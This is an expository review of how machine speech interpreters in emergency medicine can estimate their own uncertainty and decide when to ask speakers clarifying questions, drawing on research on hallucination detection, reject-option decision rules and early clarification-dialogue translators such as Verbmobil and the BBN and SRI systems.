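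Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, tested semantic entropy and other uncertainty measures on models that answer questions about recordings. They calculated how often each measure rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a general test of audio understanding, semantic entropy scored 0.84 for one model, while a measure based on word probabilities scored 0.64. This advantage became unreliable on questions that could not be answered from the recording. On those questions, asking the model to check its own answer scored 0.79 for one model but 0.52, barely above guessing, for a smaller version of it. The figures may not apply to translation, because most of the questions had a limited set of possible answers, while a sentence can be translated in many ways.

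Translating back is an older check that needs no access to the model's workings. The system translates its English back into Spanish and compares the result with what the mother said. This can catch a gross mistranslation, but it misses speech recognition errors if the comparison is with the transcript. In the Toronto test, the app transcribed "little one" as "Italy won", and a good translation of "Italy won" would come back matching that transcript. The check can also miss a double meaning, since "dizzy" comes back as *mareado* whichever sense the mother intended. Showing her the Spanish would not help her much either. Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, point out that a user who finds an error this way has no straightforward way to guide the system to a correct version.

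All these methods judge what the system produced. A different approach looks for ambiguity in what the speaker said. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, use language models to do this in four steps:

1. One model picks out phrases that could have more than one meaning.
2. Another writes possible clarifications of each phrase, such as "*mareado* here means that his head was spinning".
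3. A third answers or rewrites the original sentence several times under each combination of clarifications.
4. A program groups the results by meaning and calculates how much each clarification reduces the entropy.

If clarifying *mareado* made all ten versions agree, the entropy would fall from 0.67 to 0 and the method would attribute all of the doubt to that word. When several phrases are ambiguous, clarifying one may partly settle another. The method therefore averages each phrase's contribution over all combinations of the others, using the Shapley value, a formula economists devised for dividing the gains of cooperation. The contributions add up to the total doubt that the ambiguity causes.

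On the same scale, where 0.5 is guesswork, the method scored 0.66 at telling ambiguous trivia questions from clear ones and 0.78 on a test of ambiguous sentences. The best competing methods scored 0.61 and 0.59. Lee and colleagues also ran it on acted medical interviews in English, giving it only the conversation so far. It marked a patient's description of phlegm as "pretty dark", which could have meant pus or blood. The doctor's next question was about blood. It also marked phrases used by doctors, such as a question about hospital stays "aside from when he was born", which left it unclear whether to count a later stay in neonatal intensive care.

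These are chosen examples, and Lee and colleagues do not count how many marked phrases were truly ambiguous or how many ambiguous phrases the method missed. The method is also slow, and the main experiments on the trivia questions took about 20,000 calls to a language model.

An interpreter doesn't always need to ask about an ambiguity in the source. Washington's court interpreters keep the double meaning of "Where did the car hit you?" if the other language allows it. A detector that checks only the English would still flag the sentence. Several sampled translations would agree, because each would keep both meanings. Combining the detector with a comparison of sampled translations could therefore prevent some unnecessary interruptions.

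The table shows how useful each signal is likely to be for three problems in the emergency department. In the third problem, the mother pauses and the recogniser outputs a sentence she never said.

| Signal | Noise: *mareado* or *amarillo*? | Clear *mareado*: dizzy or nauseous? | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's probabilities | Good, unless the noise is severe | None | Poor |
| Quality estimation | Some, if it uses the audio | Poor, since "dizzy" is a good translation | Some, if it uses the audio |
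| Disagreement among samples | Good, if each sample starts from the audio | Good, if the samples differ | Uncertain |
| Translating back | None | Poor | None |
| Ambiguity detection | None | Fair, but slow | None |

### How doubt adds up in a chain

In a chain of separate programs, errors add up. Suppose the recogniser gets 95 percent of a speaker's turns right, and the translator gets 95 percent of correct transcripts right. If a recognition error always spoils the result, about 90 percent of renderings are right (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). The true figure could be a little higher, because a translation can still be right when the recogniser mishears an "um". These rates are for whole turns, however. A recogniser that gets 95 percent of *words* right would get every word of a ten-word sentence right only about 60 percent of the time, if its errors were independent.

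The translator's confidence covers only its own step, so the system has to include any doubt about the transcript in the final score. If confidence is 0.5 in *amarillo* and 0.95 in its translation, "yellow" should score about 0.48. Neither step is safe to ignore, since Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026), in *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, found that the errors in their sample were split almost equally between those that began in speech processing and those that arose in translation alone.

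A single speech-to-speech model avoids this problem, but its output probabilities mix uncertainty about the sound with uncertainty about the wording, which makes it harder to choose the right clarifying question.

### Finding the doubtful word

A low score for a whole sentence only justifies asking the speaker to repeat it, which would not settle the double meaning of *mareado*. If the system can locate the doubtful word, it can ask about that word alone. If it can also tell whether the sound or the meaning is in doubt, it can choose between asking the speaker to repeat the word and offering alternatives.

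Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built a program that runs while someone is speaking and detects words the speech recogniser may have misheard. They trained it on conversations recorded simultaneously by distant and close microphones. By comparing the two transcripts, it learned to predict which words would be transcribed differently if the audio were clearer. It also learned not to ask about words that sound alike, such as "there" and "their", because repeating them wouldn't resolve the confusion. When it detects a passage that may have been misheard, it quotes the words on either side and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them.

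The researchers then set the program so that 70 percent of the tokens it flagged were real errors and 30 percent were false alarms. On recordings of meetings, it found 39 percent of the errors that a clear recording would have fixed, compared with 26 percent for the best earlier method and 6 percent for plain entropy. On one set of dinner-party recordings, it found only 10 percent, slightly fewer than entropy did. Targeted repetition cut word errors by up to 24 percent, which is a useful gain, but the program still missed most errors.

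Sible and Chiang look for source words that the system is likely to mistranslate. A tourist who knows no German can't correct the German, but can reword the English if the system shows which word is causing trouble. A translation model represents each word as a list of numbers. Their method calculates how much the probability of the whole translation would change if those numbers shifted slightly, and treats a large change as a sign of doubt. In one sentence about Japan's first cherry blossoms, the system highlighted "blooming", which it had wrongly turned into a verb in German, and suggested "flowering" as one replacement. The method's best F1 score was 0.19, against 0.12 and 0.10 for two older methods. That accuracy might be acceptable for coloured words on a phone, which a user can ignore, but a spoken question about every flagged word would be intolerable. Still, a question to Raul's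 mother has to include the Spanish word she used, and this kind of method would supply it.

Other tools mark doubtful words in the translation, where the listener could see them. Macháček and colleagues asked native speakers to mark errors in translated recordings of a debate and a conference talk, then ran two existing tools on the same material. From English into Czech, the better tool's marks matched the human marks with an F1 of 0.39. The Czech annotator's own marks, made a month apart, matched at 0.72, so the tool did roughly half as well as a person. The text-only tool was better at finding pure translation errors, and the one that could use audio was better at finding errors that began in the speech. These numbers are rough because the study used 32 minutes of audio and one annotator for each language pair.

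### Speech that nobody spoke

Hallucinations can begin in the speech recogniser. *Live Credible Translation* (Macháček, 2025) gives a Czech example in which the recogniser transcribed background noise as *Titulky vytvořil JohnyX* ("subtitles created by JohnyX"). A doctor would ignore that line, but might well believe an invented sentence about a symptom.

How often a recogniser invents content depends heavily on the recording. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), an earlier study found invented content in about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts, and about 38 percent of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026), which used a harder set of real recordings, annotators found it in 23.8 percent of a recent Whisper model's outputs. In *Whisper-Aware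 LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers wrote text for 25 to 29 percent of files that contained only noise, while a model that had learned to represent uncertainty in the signal did so for 4.5 percent.

Whisper's own confidence values are of little help in detecting invented text. It calculates the average probability of its words, the amount of repetition and the chance that nobody is speaking, but a detector using these three values reached an F1 of only 0.24. Jasiński and colleagues reached 0.62 to 0.66 by training a second program on the model's internal states as it wrote. These states evidently contain signs of invention that the standard scores don't reflect. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering such states cut invented text on recordings without speech from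 87 to 27 percent for a large Whisper model. Single invented words are harder to catch. The inventions that every detector in the Jasiński study missed were almost all short grammatical words, such as "was".

When the mother has said nothing, asking her to repeat herself would only confuse her. A system that detects an invented sentence in time should drop it, or tell both people that the audio is too noisy to translate.

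### Unfamiliar voices and languages

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that invented speech is more common with people who make long pauses, a symptom of aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke. Accuracy also varies by accent. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) gives Whisper's accuracy as 100 percent on Midwestern American English and 61.4 percent on Malaysian-accented English. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) compared 26 groups of second-language English speakers and found large jumps in error for accents that were rare in the training data.

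A speech system's confidence does not always fall when its accuracy does, which makes its errors more dangerous. A survey, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), concludes that a system can rank its outputs correctly and still give systematically misleading confidence scores for certain groups, including speakers with under-represented accents. The survey's evidence comes from tasks such as detecting voice disorders, so the size of the effect in interpreting is unknown. Suppose an interpreting system asks the speaker to repeat whenever its score falls below 0.7. It will fail to flag errors for a patient whose speech it scores too high, and it will keep asking a patient whose speech it scores too low to repeat words it heard correctly.

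Adjusting the scores separately for each group narrowed the gaps in one of the surveyed tasks, though an interpreter would first have to work out which group a patient belonged to. The survey also cites a 2016 proof that limits what such adjustments can achieve. If errors are more common in one group than another, no imperfect score can be calibrated within both groups and also produce the same rates of missed errors and false alarms for both at every cut-off. A patient's mood may matter too, since *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that recognisers' confidence varied with the speaker's emotion. A mother may therefore get different scores when she is frightened in an emergency department than at a routine appointment.

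The tools that check translations can also fail in some languages. The text-based tool that had done best on Czech marked almost nothing in translations from English into Hebrew, and its F1 fell to 0.02. Macháček's team suspects that its training included too little Hebrew. A doctor looking at a screen without marks couldn't tell whether the translation was sound or the checker was failing.

### Ambiguity that leaves no trace

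Some doubts don't show up in the scores. Suppose that *mareado* means "dizzy" in 97 of every 100 cases in a model's training data and "nauseous" in the other three. The recogniser identifies the word easily, the translator gives "dizzy" a probability of 0.97, and ten sampled translations are probably all the same. If patients use the word in the same proportions, the score is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same 0.97 for the patients who mean "nauseous" as for everyone else. Whether a 3 percent chance of error justifies interrupting to ask depends on how much harm the error could do.

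Better confidence scores won't solve this, because only the mother knows which meaning she intended. The system would need to recognise that her word has two meanings even when one is far more likely, as Lee and colleagues' method tries to do. A simpler safeguard is for medical interpreters to list, for each pair of languages, words such as *mareado* and *intoxicado* that the system should check whatever the score.

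Grammar allows a similar check. In one of Macháček's examples, an English speaker says that the doctor met the patient, pauses, and adds "that she cured". A live translator into Czech has to choose a masculine or feminine word for the doctor before the pause, and may choose the masculine with high confidence. But a simple rule could detect that the English so far hasn't given the doctor's gender, and the system could then wait for the rest of the sentence or mark the word as provisional.

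## How likely and how serious must an error be to justify an interruption?

If *mareado* means "nauseous" for only 3 patients in every 100, an interpreter can either accept 3 errors or ask all 100 patients what they mean. Engineers have worked on a simpler version of this choice since the 1950s, when designing machines that can decline to answer.

### Declining to answer

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read worn or badly printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. The designer set a penalty for each outcome beforehand, and the machine chose the option with the lowest expected penalty.

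Suppose a machine that reads characters receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong reading, *t* for rejecting a character and nothing for a right reading. If its best guess has a chance *p* of being wrong, guessing carries an average penalty of *p*, so the machine should reject the character whenever *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.1, it should reject any character for which its best guess has less than a 90 percent chance of being right. This is Chow's rule, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out how errors and rejections trade off under it. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections, if the machine uses the true probabilities. Real systems have only estimates, so separate thresholds for different kinds of answer can work better than a single one. For example, a machine interpreter might need a stricter threshold for drug names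 if its confidence scores are less reliable for them.

In selective prediction, a model can decline to answer where it is likely to be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe this with two measures. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. If an interpreter translates 80 of 100 sentences, declines the other 20 and gets 4 of the 80 wrong, its coverage is 80 percent and its risk is 5 percent.

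A more cautious model usually makes fewer errors but answers less often. A designer can therefore set a limit on risk, such as 2 percent, and look for the model that answers most often within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents this as an alternative to assigning a penalty to each outcome. The limit may suit a hospital that can't say how much harm an interruption does but knows how many wrong doses it would tolerate.

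A very strict error limit can leave the model able to answer very little, though. El-Yaniv and Wiener examined a limit of zero errors. Their method answers only when all the decision rules that fit the training examples agree. They proved that for linear classifiers, a common family of models, any method that guarantees zero errors must decline everything in the worst case. They also assumed that a perfect rule exists, but there is none for *mareado*, since two patients can say the same sentence and mean different things.

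*Translate Smart, not Hard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that passes difficult texts to a stronger model. A small model translated a set of texts, a quality estimator scored the results, and a model ten times as large retranslated those with the lowest scores. In human ratings of 500 English texts translated into Spanish and Japanese, the combined system did about as well as the large model alone while using it for only 30 to 50 percent of the texts. One reason is that the large model did better on only 43 percent of individual texts, according to an automatic measure. Choosing which texts to retranslate by the small model's own probabilities worked about as well as choosing them at random.

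A live interpreter couldn't rank finished translations against each other, as Farinhas and colleagues did, because it has to decide about each sentence before it hears the rest of the conversation. It would need a fixed cut-off, which they avoided because a good one is hard to choose. Zouhar and colleagues add that the quality score may be unreliable, so in legal or medical work it would be better to ignore a high score that comes with very low confidence.

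### What a question adds

Asking Raul's mother what she meant by *mareado* can give the system information that even a stronger translation model would lack. If the system simply declined to translate the word, the doctor would still not know the symptom.

Decision theorists measure this benefit as the value of information, which is the expected result of the best choice after hearing the answer minus the expected result of the best choice now. Suppose the system assigns a 60 percent chance to "dizzy" and 40 percent to "nauseous", and a wrong symptom would do 20 units of harm. If it says "dizzy" now, the expected harm is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Asking "Was his head spinning, or did he feel like vomiting?" would remove that harm if the mother answered clearly, so the question is worth 8 units. Asking "Did you say *mareado*?" is worth nothing, because her answer would not change the system's choice.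 If the time and patience each question takes up count as 1 unit of harm, the net value is 7 units for the first question and −1 for the second.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into language-model assistants. The assistant estimates how likely each possibility is, predicts the answers to several questions, and asks the best one only if its value exceeds the penalty for asking. One test was a guessing game with two versions. Identifying the correct animal out of 100 earned 1 point, and identifying the correct disease out of 15 earned 10. When the penalty per question was the same in both versions, the assistant asked about the disease for several more rounds than one that stopped at a fixed level of confidence.

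The method usually matched or beat fixed confidence thresholds, even when the researchers had tuned those thresholds for each task. It did less well when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, while the best alternative scored 3.65. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than the zero it would have earned by asking nothing. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, which is a bad sign for medical interpreting.

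Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program much older than language models. LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was intermediate, and opened the calendar if it was high. Each threshold was the probability at which two neighbouring options had the same expected value. The thresholds changed with the situation, since an unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work.

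LookOut could do nothing with little harm, because the user could still open the calendar by hand. An interpreter lacks that option, because if it says nothing, the doctor doesn't get the mother's answer.

In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, Paek and Horvitz (2000) extended the approach to spoken conversation, where a system can also compare the burden of asking now with the burden of sorting out a misunderstanding later. Their prototype receptionist estimated where the problem was before choosing a question. When a visitor was looking at the camera but the speech recogniser's output was garbled, the receptionist said it might not have heard properly and asked the visitor to repeat what they had said. These papers show how such systems work but don't test whether people preferred them to simpler ones.

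### A rule for asking

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for an interpreter. Let *p* be the chance that a rendering is wrong, *L* the loss if the error passes, *r* the chance that a question repairs an error, and *c* the cost of the interruption. The two options have these expected losses:

- Say nothing: *pL*
- Ask: *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

The interpreter that asks always pays for the interruption, and it still suffers the loss if there was an error and the question failed to fix it. Asking is better when *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

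***p* > *c* / (*rL*)**

If a question always works, *r* is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule, with *c*/*L* as the penalty for a rejection. The table and the calculations after it use illustrative numbers. An interruption carries a penalty of 1 unit, and a question repairs 80 percent of errors.

| What the speaker is talking about | Loss if an error passes | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
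| Small talk | 2 | 62.5 percent |
| A symptom | 20 | 6.25 percent |
| A drug dose | 100 | 1.25 percent |

On these figures, the interpreter should guess at a pleasantry even when its guess is probably wrong, but should check a dose it is 98 percent sure of. For *mareado*, with its 3 percent chance of meaning "nauseous", asking is worthwhile only if the wrong symptom would do at least 42 times as much harm as the interruption. That is higher than the table's figure for an ordinary symptom, but it might be realistic in an emergency department if the difference between dizziness and nausea could change what the doctor tests for.

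The chance that asking will fix the error matters as much as the stakes. In the Toronto test, repetition fixed only about 44 percent of misinterpretations. Using that figure instead of 80 percent raises the threshold to 2.3 percent for a dose and above 100 percent for small talk, so the interpreter should never ask about small talk. A question that fixes more errors would lower both thresholds.

A question can also spoil a correct rendering, as when Raul turned his mother's *pálido* into "paralyzed". If *s* is the chance of that happening, asking is worthwhile only when *prL* is greater than *c* + (1 − *p*)*sL*. If *s* is 1 percent, the threshold for a dose roughly doubles, to 2.5 percent. The threshold then stays above about 1.2 percent however high the stakes, because higher stakes also increase the harm from errors that the question causes.

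People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) defines "expected regret" as the expected loss from acting now compared with acting on full information. For an interpreter choosing between two meanings, this is *pL*. In one of the paper's experiments, about 120 people imagined hearing requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Other scenarios involved more serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they would be to ask or to act, from 0 to 100.

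Having two possible actions instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but a third added nothing. More serious mistakes raised it by only 4 or 5 points, so the stakes had the effect the rule predicts, but it was fairly weak. An interpreter that copied these people might not ask often enough about doses. However, the participants were only imagining the situations and had no doctor waiting while they asked.

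### The effect of false alarms

A machine interpreter has to estimate which of its renderings are wrong, and its detector will flag some that are correct. Suppose a conversation contains 100 utterances and the system renders 5 of them wrongly. The detector catches 4 of the 5 errors but also flags 10 percent of the 95 correct renderings, or 9.5 on average. The system therefore interrupts 13.5 times on average, and only about 30 percent of those interruptions concern a real error.

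About four of every thirteen questions are useful, and whether that is enough depends on the stakes. If the system never asks, all 5 errors pass, for a loss of 5*L*. If it asks whenever the detector flags something, the interruptions add up to a loss of 13.5. It also misses one error and fails to repair a fifth of the other four, which adds 1.8*L*. The table compares these policies with asking about every utterance, still counting each interruption as a loss of 1 and assuming an 80 percent chance of repair.

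| Loss per error | Never ask | Ask when the detector finds doubt | Ask every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (small talk) | 10 | 17.1 | 102 |
| 20 (symptoms) | 100 | 49.5 | 120 |
| 100 (doses) | 500 | 193.5 | 200 |

The detector halves the total loss when the conversation is about symptoms, even though most of its questions are unnecessary, but in small talk it makes the conversation worse than never interrupting would. Using it becomes worthwhile when an error is a little over 4 times as harmful as an interruption.

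For doses, asking every time is almost as good as using the detector, because a rendering that the detector passes still has about a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong, just under the 1.25 percent threshold for interrupting. Callers to British directory enquiries also repeated numbers back without waiting for a reason to doubt them.

As translation improves, false alarms make up a larger share of interruptions. Suppose a new model makes 1 error in 100 utterances instead of 5, while the detector works as before. The detector now interrupts an average of 10.7 times per 100 utterances, and fewer than 8 percent of those interruptions concern a real error. For symptoms, asking would reduce the total loss only from 20 to 17.9. Improving the translation without improving the detector could therefore produce a system whose questions are hardly worth answering.

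### What the rule leaves out

To use the rule, a system has to judge the stakes from speech it may have misheard. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and noise turns it into a remark about the weather, a system that relies on the transcript alone will treat it as small talk. A better system would also consider what else the patient might have said. If the remark is 90 percent likely to be about the weather and 10 percent likely to be about an allergy, and missing an allergy counts as a loss of 100, going ahead has an expected loss of at least 10, which easily justifies a question. The conversation so far can also help, because any unclear answer to "Are you allergic to any medicines?" is important. These methods fail if the system's list of possible readings doesn't include what the patient actually said.

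The system also needs very precise probabilities when the stakes are high. To apply the threshold for a dose, it would have to distinguish a 1 percent chance of error from a 2 percent chance, and even a well-calibrated recogniser can be off by more than that. Confirming every dose would be simpler and, on the figures above, only slightly more disruptive.

Interruptions also don't all carry the same penalty. In *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, Paek and Horvitz (1999) had their receptionist assign a higher penalty to each further question about the same request, and suggested that the penalty might grow exponentially. If it doubled each time, a fourth question would carry a penalty of 8 units. The threshold would then be 50 percent for a symptom and 10 percent for a dose. In the later paper, a program for controlling slides kept misunderstanding a user and asking for confirmation.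 After the third turn, it calculated that troubleshooting the conversation was better than asking for confirmation again. If that failed too, it could only apologise and stop. A machine interpreter in a hospital could call a human interpreter instead.

The rule also treats each utterance separately. If people will tolerate only a few questions in a consultation, the system should save them for the renderings where asking helps most, which may mean not asking about an early doubt even though it passes the threshold. Waiting a few seconds may also settle a doubt without a question.

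The wording also affects how much an interruption bothers people. In the 1999 paper, 104 people rated replies from an imaginary receptionist who had not understood them. They preferred "I'm sorry, can you repeat that?" to "I'm sorry, I need more information." Paek and Horvitz considered having the system pretend that it had misheard, because people might find that less irritating. But if an interpreter is unsure what a word means, asking the speaker to repeat it would not help.

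A harder problem is that *L* and *c* need a common unit. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that an overlong answer wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and that there is no obvious way to compare the two. In a clinic, the doctor loses the time and the patient suffers most of the harm from an error. Suppose the doctor thinks a wrong symptom is 10 times as bad as an interruption and the mother thinks it is 50 times as bad. Their thresholds would be 12.5 percent and 2.5 percent, so at a 5 percent chance of error she would want the interpreter to ask and the doctor would not.

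LookOut avoided this conflict by letting its user set the values, but an interpreter has at least two users. A limit on risk doesn't avoid it either, because someone must choose the limit. One reasonable compromise would be for the hospital to set minimum values for matters such as doses, allergies and consent, which neither speaker could lower, and to let the speakers adjust the rest.

Finally, people will notice some errors without being asked, so *L* should be the average loss after allowing for that chance. Suppose an error would cause a loss of 20 if it went unnoticed, but there is a 90 percent chance that the doctor will spot it and clear it up, with a loss of 2. The average loss is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and the threshold rises from 6.25 percent to about 33 percent. *L* should be reduced by less if the doctor is likely to notice only after ordering the wrong test, since the loss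 from a corrected error is then much greater than 2.

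## Have speech translators that ask questions worked?

Since the 1990s, engineers have built speech translators that ask the speaker questions. On sentences designed to cause trouble, the questions corrected many words that the translator would otherwise have got wrong. But when people talked freely in a 2015 trial, they did no better overall with the questions on than off.

### Yes-or-no questions in the 1990s

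Verbmobil, a project funded by the German government, built a prototype that translated conversations between people arranging appointments. *Clarification Dialogues as Measure to Increase Robustness in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Maier, Reithinger and Alexandersson, 1997) describes three situations in which the prototype questioned the speaker. When it recognized a word that it often confused with another, such as *fünfzehn* (fifteen) and *fünfzig* (fifty), it asked which one the speaker had said. When it detected an unknown word, it repeated the word and asked whether it was a name. If someone proposed 31 April, it said that the date did not exist and suggested 30 April.

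The designers worded the options as yes-or-no questions because their separate recogniser for those two answers was almost always right. This largely avoided mishearing the reply too. If the speaker rejected every option or stayed silent for too long, the system asked them to reword the whole sentence. The designers also left out questions whose purpose few speakers would have understood, such as whether they had said *Halle* (hall) or *fahren* (to drive), two words the system tended to confuse.

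The system interrupted too often when all three kinds of question were switched on. Detlev Krause had run simulations in which a hidden person operated the system, and found that interruptions stressed users, hurt their performance and made them less willing to accept the system. Maier and colleagues therefore made it possible to switch off each kind of question. They did not measure whether the questions improved the translations.

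### Two systems for English and Iraqi Arabic

The US defence research agency DARPA funded more ambitious systems through its BOLT programme to help English speakers, often soldiers, talk with speakers of Iraqi Arabic. The research company BBN built one of them. *Active Error Detection and Resolution for Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Prasad, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of BBN's system on 103 English utterances, each written to cause one of seven kinds of error. The table shows how many times the Arabic conveyed the troublesome word or phrase correctly, before and after the system asked its questions.

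| Planted problem | Example | Utterances | Right before questions | Right after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name missing from the vocabulary | "Gonzales" becomes "guns all us" | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Other missing word | "extortionate" becomes "extort unit" | 46 | 3 | 20 |
| Word with two senses | "tanks" (vehicles or containers) | 18 | 4 | 10 |
| Words that sound alike | "fare" and "fair" | 15 | 4 | 5 |
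| Mispronunciation | "wash" becomes "worse" | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Idiom | "the whole nine yards" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfinished sentence | "Can you tell me what these" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All | | 103 | 13 | 48 |

The system began each question by reading back the sentence it had recognised. If it suspected that part of the sentence was a name, it played the speaker's recording of that part and asked whether it was a name. If the speaker said yes, the system inserted the recording into the Arabic translation, so the listener heard "Gonzales" in the speaker's voice and nobody had to spell it. For most other recognition errors, it asked the speaker to rephrase. When the system misheard "subsist" in "Are your wages enough to subsist on?", one speaker rephrased the question as "do you make enough money".

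When a word had several senses, the system compared its own translation with other evidence, such as a program that predicted the sense from the surrounding words. It asked only if they disagreed. For "the man in charge", it listed command, payment and accusation as numbered meanings of "charge". In the emergency department, a Spanish version could have offered Raul's mother "head spinning" and "about to vomit" in the same way, but only if someone had put *mareado* on its list of ambiguous words.

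Speakers could also say "Go Ahead" at any point to make the system translate what it had. This let them quickly dismiss a false alarm, but speakers who knew no Arabic had little idea what they were approving. When the system warned one speaker that it might not translate the idiom "dead space" accurately, the speaker told it to go ahead anyway.

Asking questions raised the share of troublesome words and phrases conveyed correctly from 12.6 to 46.6 percent, with an average of 1.4 clarification turns per repair. Prasad and colleagues summarise this as resolving 47 percent of the errors, which is generous because that figure includes the 13 utterances that were right from the start. Of the 90 that began wrong, the questions fixed a net 35, or 39 percent.

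The system correctly identified only 33 percent of the planted problems, though it put 59 percent into a category whose questions could have led to a repair. It recognised only one of the five unfinished sentences as unfinished, but it eventually translated all five correctly, presumably because any question gave the speaker a chance to start again.

A clear answer did not guarantee a good translation either. In a separate test on 164 sentences, each with one ambiguous word, BBN's team gave the translator the correct sense. Translations with the wrong sense fell from 68 to 22, but those with the correct sense rose only from 95 to 108, because in 34 cases the translator had no usable translation for the sense it was given. Current language models should have much less trouble, since they were trained on far more examples of each sense.

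### Asking about one word

SRI International, another research company, concentrated on locating the error precisely enough to ask about it alone. Ayan, Mandal and colleagues (2013), in *Can You Give Me Another Word for Hyperbaric?*, describe a system that works through these steps:

1. It estimates the chance that each recognised word is wrong, using the recogniser's confidence, the grammar of the sentence, and the pitch, loudness and timing of the speech.
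2. It marks the most suspicious stretch and predicts what kind of word belongs there, such as a noun, a verb or a name.
3. It chooses a question to suit the problem. It might ask the speaker to spell a name, give another word, choose between two meanings or fill a gap, as in "collect some what?"
4. It merges the answer with the original sentence and checks the result for further errors.
5. It translates the sentence, and asks again if the translator does not know a word.

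The recogniser turned "hyperbaric" into "hyper bar ick". When the speaker said "the high pressure chamber" instead, the system produced "where is the high pressure chamber" and translated that. Names could take longer. When the system heard "Hawija Street" as "all i just street", it asked whether part of it was a name and then asked the speaker to spell it.

To avoid unnecessary questions, Ayan and colleagues set the detector to favour precision (the share of flagged stretches that really are wrong) over recall (the share of errors it finds). Compared with using the recogniser's confidence alone, this raised precision from 60 to 80 percent but lowered recall by 10 percent. About one flag in five would then be a false alarm, instead of two in five. A missed error leaves the speakers no worse off than they would be with a translator that never asks questions, whereas a false alarm takes up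 their time and may confuse them, though the balance would be different for drug doses.

The US standards agency NIST, which ran BOLT's evaluations, supplied 121 English sentences with one planted problem each. In 88 of them, SRI's system obtained wording that matched what the speaker meant. It then translated the problem word or phrase correctly in 54, partly correctly in 23 and wrongly in 11. In the other 33 sentences, it either missed the error or failed to clear it up. The system therefore translated the problem word or phrase fully correctly in 45 percent of all the sentences, which is close to BBN's figure. But Ayan and colleagues do not report how many it would have translated correctly without asking questions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

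### Using the answer

People answer a question about a missing word in many ways, which makes it difficult to merge the answer into the original sentence. A speaker asked about "hyperbaric" might give a single word, repeat the whole sentence or begin with "I said that". Another might say "the chamber for oxygen therapy", which has the right meaning but doesn't fit the gap before "chamber".

*Reranked Aligners for Interactive Transcript Correction* (Favre, Rouvier and Bechet) presents a better way for SRI's system to merge a speaker's answer into the original sentence. The method lines up the words of the two, allowing for words that sound alike or have similar meanings. It tries several alignments, and a small neural network picks the most promising result. The researchers tested it on 70 spoken exchanges in which the recogniser had made at least one error. It produced exactly the right sentence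 about 88 percent of the time when given perfect transcripts of both sentence and answer, but only about 27 percent of the time when given the recogniser's real output.

The method still reduced the share of wrong words from 30.6 to 21.0 percent. SRI's earlier method, which asked a question and merged the answer, left it at 30.6 percent on these recordings. The test was hard because most of the errors came from words missing from the recogniser's vocabulary, but it was easier in one respect because Favre and colleagues assumed that the system had already found the right stretch to ask about. The gap between 88 and 27 percent suggests that the main obstacle was recognising speech correctly, including the answers. Verbmobil's yes-or-no questions largely avoided this obstacle, but they could only offer alternatives the system had already generated.

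Identifying a misheard word can be useful even when the correct word is unknown. A misheard word often spoils the translation of its neighbours. In *Source-Error Aware Phrase-Based Decoding for Robust Conversational Spoken Language Translation*, Ananthakrishnan, Chen and colleagues changed BBN's translator to keep doubtful words from influencing the rest of the sentence. One standard measure of quality improved by 3.2 percent when they specified exactly which words were wrong, but fell slightly when an automatic detector identified them. They suggest asking the speaker to confirm the errors, which would be more reliable than using a detector.

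### When the question makes no sense

A system that misjudges an error may ask something absurd. *Detecting Inappropriate Clarification Requests in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Liu, Sloan and colleagues, 2014) studied how people respond to such questions. Seventeen Americans read sentences aloud to a simulated system and answered 1,938 prepared questions, of which 63 percent were deliberately inappropriate. The researchers based the inappropriate questions on mistakes that SRI's translator had made. Some were requests to spell an ordinary phrase as if it were a name. Others offered a choice between two wrong meanings, or repeated misheard words, as in "Supplies of I see them what?"

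Some people corrected the system. When it mistook "dole out punishment" for a name and asked for the spelling, one speaker replied that it was a phrase. Others ignored the question and gave the information the system should have asked for. After a garbled question about "perbaric", one speaker said "Hyperbaric chamber."

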